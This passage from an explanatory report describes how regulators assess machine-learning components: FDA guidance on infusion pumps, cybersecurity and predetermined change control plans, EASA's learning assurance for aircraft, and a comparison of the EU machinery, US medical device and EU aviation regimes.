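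The FDA's guidance *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*, proposed in 2010 and completed in 2014, recommends that pump makers submit a safety assurance case. It also lists hazards for them to consider, such as air in the tubing, blocked flow and user errors. A reviewer can check the case against this list for omissions, which is harder when the only hazard log is the maker's own. But a maker may stop looking for hazards once it has dealt with those on the list.

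FDA guidance recommends assurance cases for infusion pumps, but not for medical devices in general. Makers don't have to follow the guidance if they can satisfy the law in another way. Most infusion pumps reach the market through a procedure in which the maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The assurance case adds an argument about hazards to this comparison.

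Cybersecurity rules are stricter. Since March 2023, US law has required makers of devices that contain software and can connect to the internet to include three things in a new application:

- a plan for finding and dealing with vulnerabilities after sale, including a procedure for disclosing them
- processes that give reasonable assurance of security, with regular patches and faster ones for critical flaws
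- a software bill of materials

The FDA can refuse a medical device application that lacks required cybersecurity information. Its guidance recommends a secure-development lifecycle and asks for threat models, descriptions of the device's architecture and results of security tests. Makers of hospital pumps and warehouse robots can use much of the same kind of security evidence.

### Approving changes in advance

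A maker that retrains a medical device's network would often need a new FDA review. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency authority to approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the maker will check them. The maker can then release those changes without another application. In 2024, the FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled software. It recommends three parts:

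1. A description of each planned change.
2. A protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with limits that the new version must meet.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

For example, the plan for software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans might allow the maker to retrain it for new models of scanner, provided it finds at least 90% of strokes overall and on each type of scanner. If a new version finds 475 of 500 strokes (95%) but only 41 of the 50 on a new scanner (82%), the maker can't release it under the plan. Teaching the software to detect tumours would change its intended use, so that would need a separate application.

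The limits offer little protection if the maker can keep testing new versions until one passes. If each unacceptable version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the maker tests 20 of them on independent samples, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The plan therefore needs rules for how many attempts the maker may make and when it must collect new test data.

A series of small changes could also add up to a large one. US law partly guards against this by requiring a company that compares a new device with one changed under such a plan to use the version from before those changes. This keeps gradual drift from lowering the standard for the next device, but the maker must still monitor the device already in use because its performance could get worse.

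These plans would suit many changes to the warehouse robot's detector. The maker could commit in advance to retraining for new clothing, with separate limits for crouching people and for everyone else. It couldn't write a useful plan for a change that nobody had foreseen, such as a network that starts controlling the steering directly.

### Machine learning in aircraft

Aviation authorities require stronger evidence than certifiers of robots or medical devices. On a large airliner, the average probability of a catastrophic failure must be no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence through testing alone would take about three billion flight hours without a failure. Engineers therefore rely on redundancy, analysis and strict development processes such as DO-178C, but they can learn little about a neural network from DO-178C's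 measures of test coverage.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its proposed alternative "learning assurance". It began developing the idea with Daedalean, a Swiss company whose neural network finds runways in camera images, and the two published a first report in 2020. Developers define the operating conditions and write requirements for the data. They then train the model, verify it on separate data, install it in the aircraft's computer and check that it still behaves as it did in training. The steps resemble those of AMLAS, but EASA expresses them as objectives to meet rather than an argument to complete.

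EASA's March 2024 concept paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, leaving more autonomous ones for later. In November 2025 the agency published its first formal proposal on trustworthy AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, for comment. It planned a second proposal to adapt the general requirements to particular fields, such as aircraft design and air-traffic management. EASA can also set special conditions for an individual design that uses novel technology existing rules don't address.

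Committees from SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are jointly writing an industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, that is meant to supply the detailed process. The draft separates designing and training a model from implementing it in software or hardware. Developers must describe the trained model precisely enough for other engineers to implement it and show that the result is equivalent. The standard was still a draft when EASA opened its consultation in 2025.

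Aviation documents are clearer about frozen networks than the Machinery Regulation, under which a robot maker can still dispute whether the special rules apply to a frozen network. EASA's concept paper and the draft standard cover models that finish learning before they enter service, but not models that keep learning in flight, so a frozen network in an aircraft clearly needs special evidence. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 AI roadmap also distinguishes "learned" from "learning" AI.

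### Three ways of judging a learned component

| | Robots and other machinery (EU) | Medical devices (US) | Aircraft (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Usually the maker; a notified body if self-evolving machine learning performs a safety function | The FDA, for devices that need its clearance or approval | EASA, which lets approved design organisations make some decisions |
| Is an argued case required? | No | No; recommended for infusion pumps | No single case; applicants show that they meet agreed requirements |
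| Main evidence | Risk assessment, technical file, tests, protection against corruption | Comparison with an existing device or clinical evidence, tests, cybersecurity records | Safety analysis, development records, tests; learning assurance under the proposed rules |
| Updates | The maker must tell the notified body about changes that may affect a certified type's compliance | The maker can release changes within an approved plan; other significant changes need review | Major changes generally need EASA's approval; approved organisations can handle minor ones |

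The differences would matter if the maker had to retrain the warehouse robot's network for a new safety vest. With a plan like the FDA's, the maker could release the new version as soon as the network met limits that an authority had already accepted. Under aviation rules, it would first have to determine whether the change was major. With a type certificate under the Machinery Regulation, it would have to assess whether the new weights affected compliance. If the maker had decided that a frozen network didn't need a notified body, it could assess the update without one.

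Under the Machinery Regulation, a change that the manufacturer foresaw is not a "substantial modification". But the regulation doesn't require an authority to approve the manufacturer's plans, whereas the FDA does. The Commission could fill this gap in the delegated acts by letting notified bodies approve a range of updates and the limits each update must meet. Robot makers could then patch a dangerous weakness quickly, and an independent body would already have agreed on what counts as an improvement.
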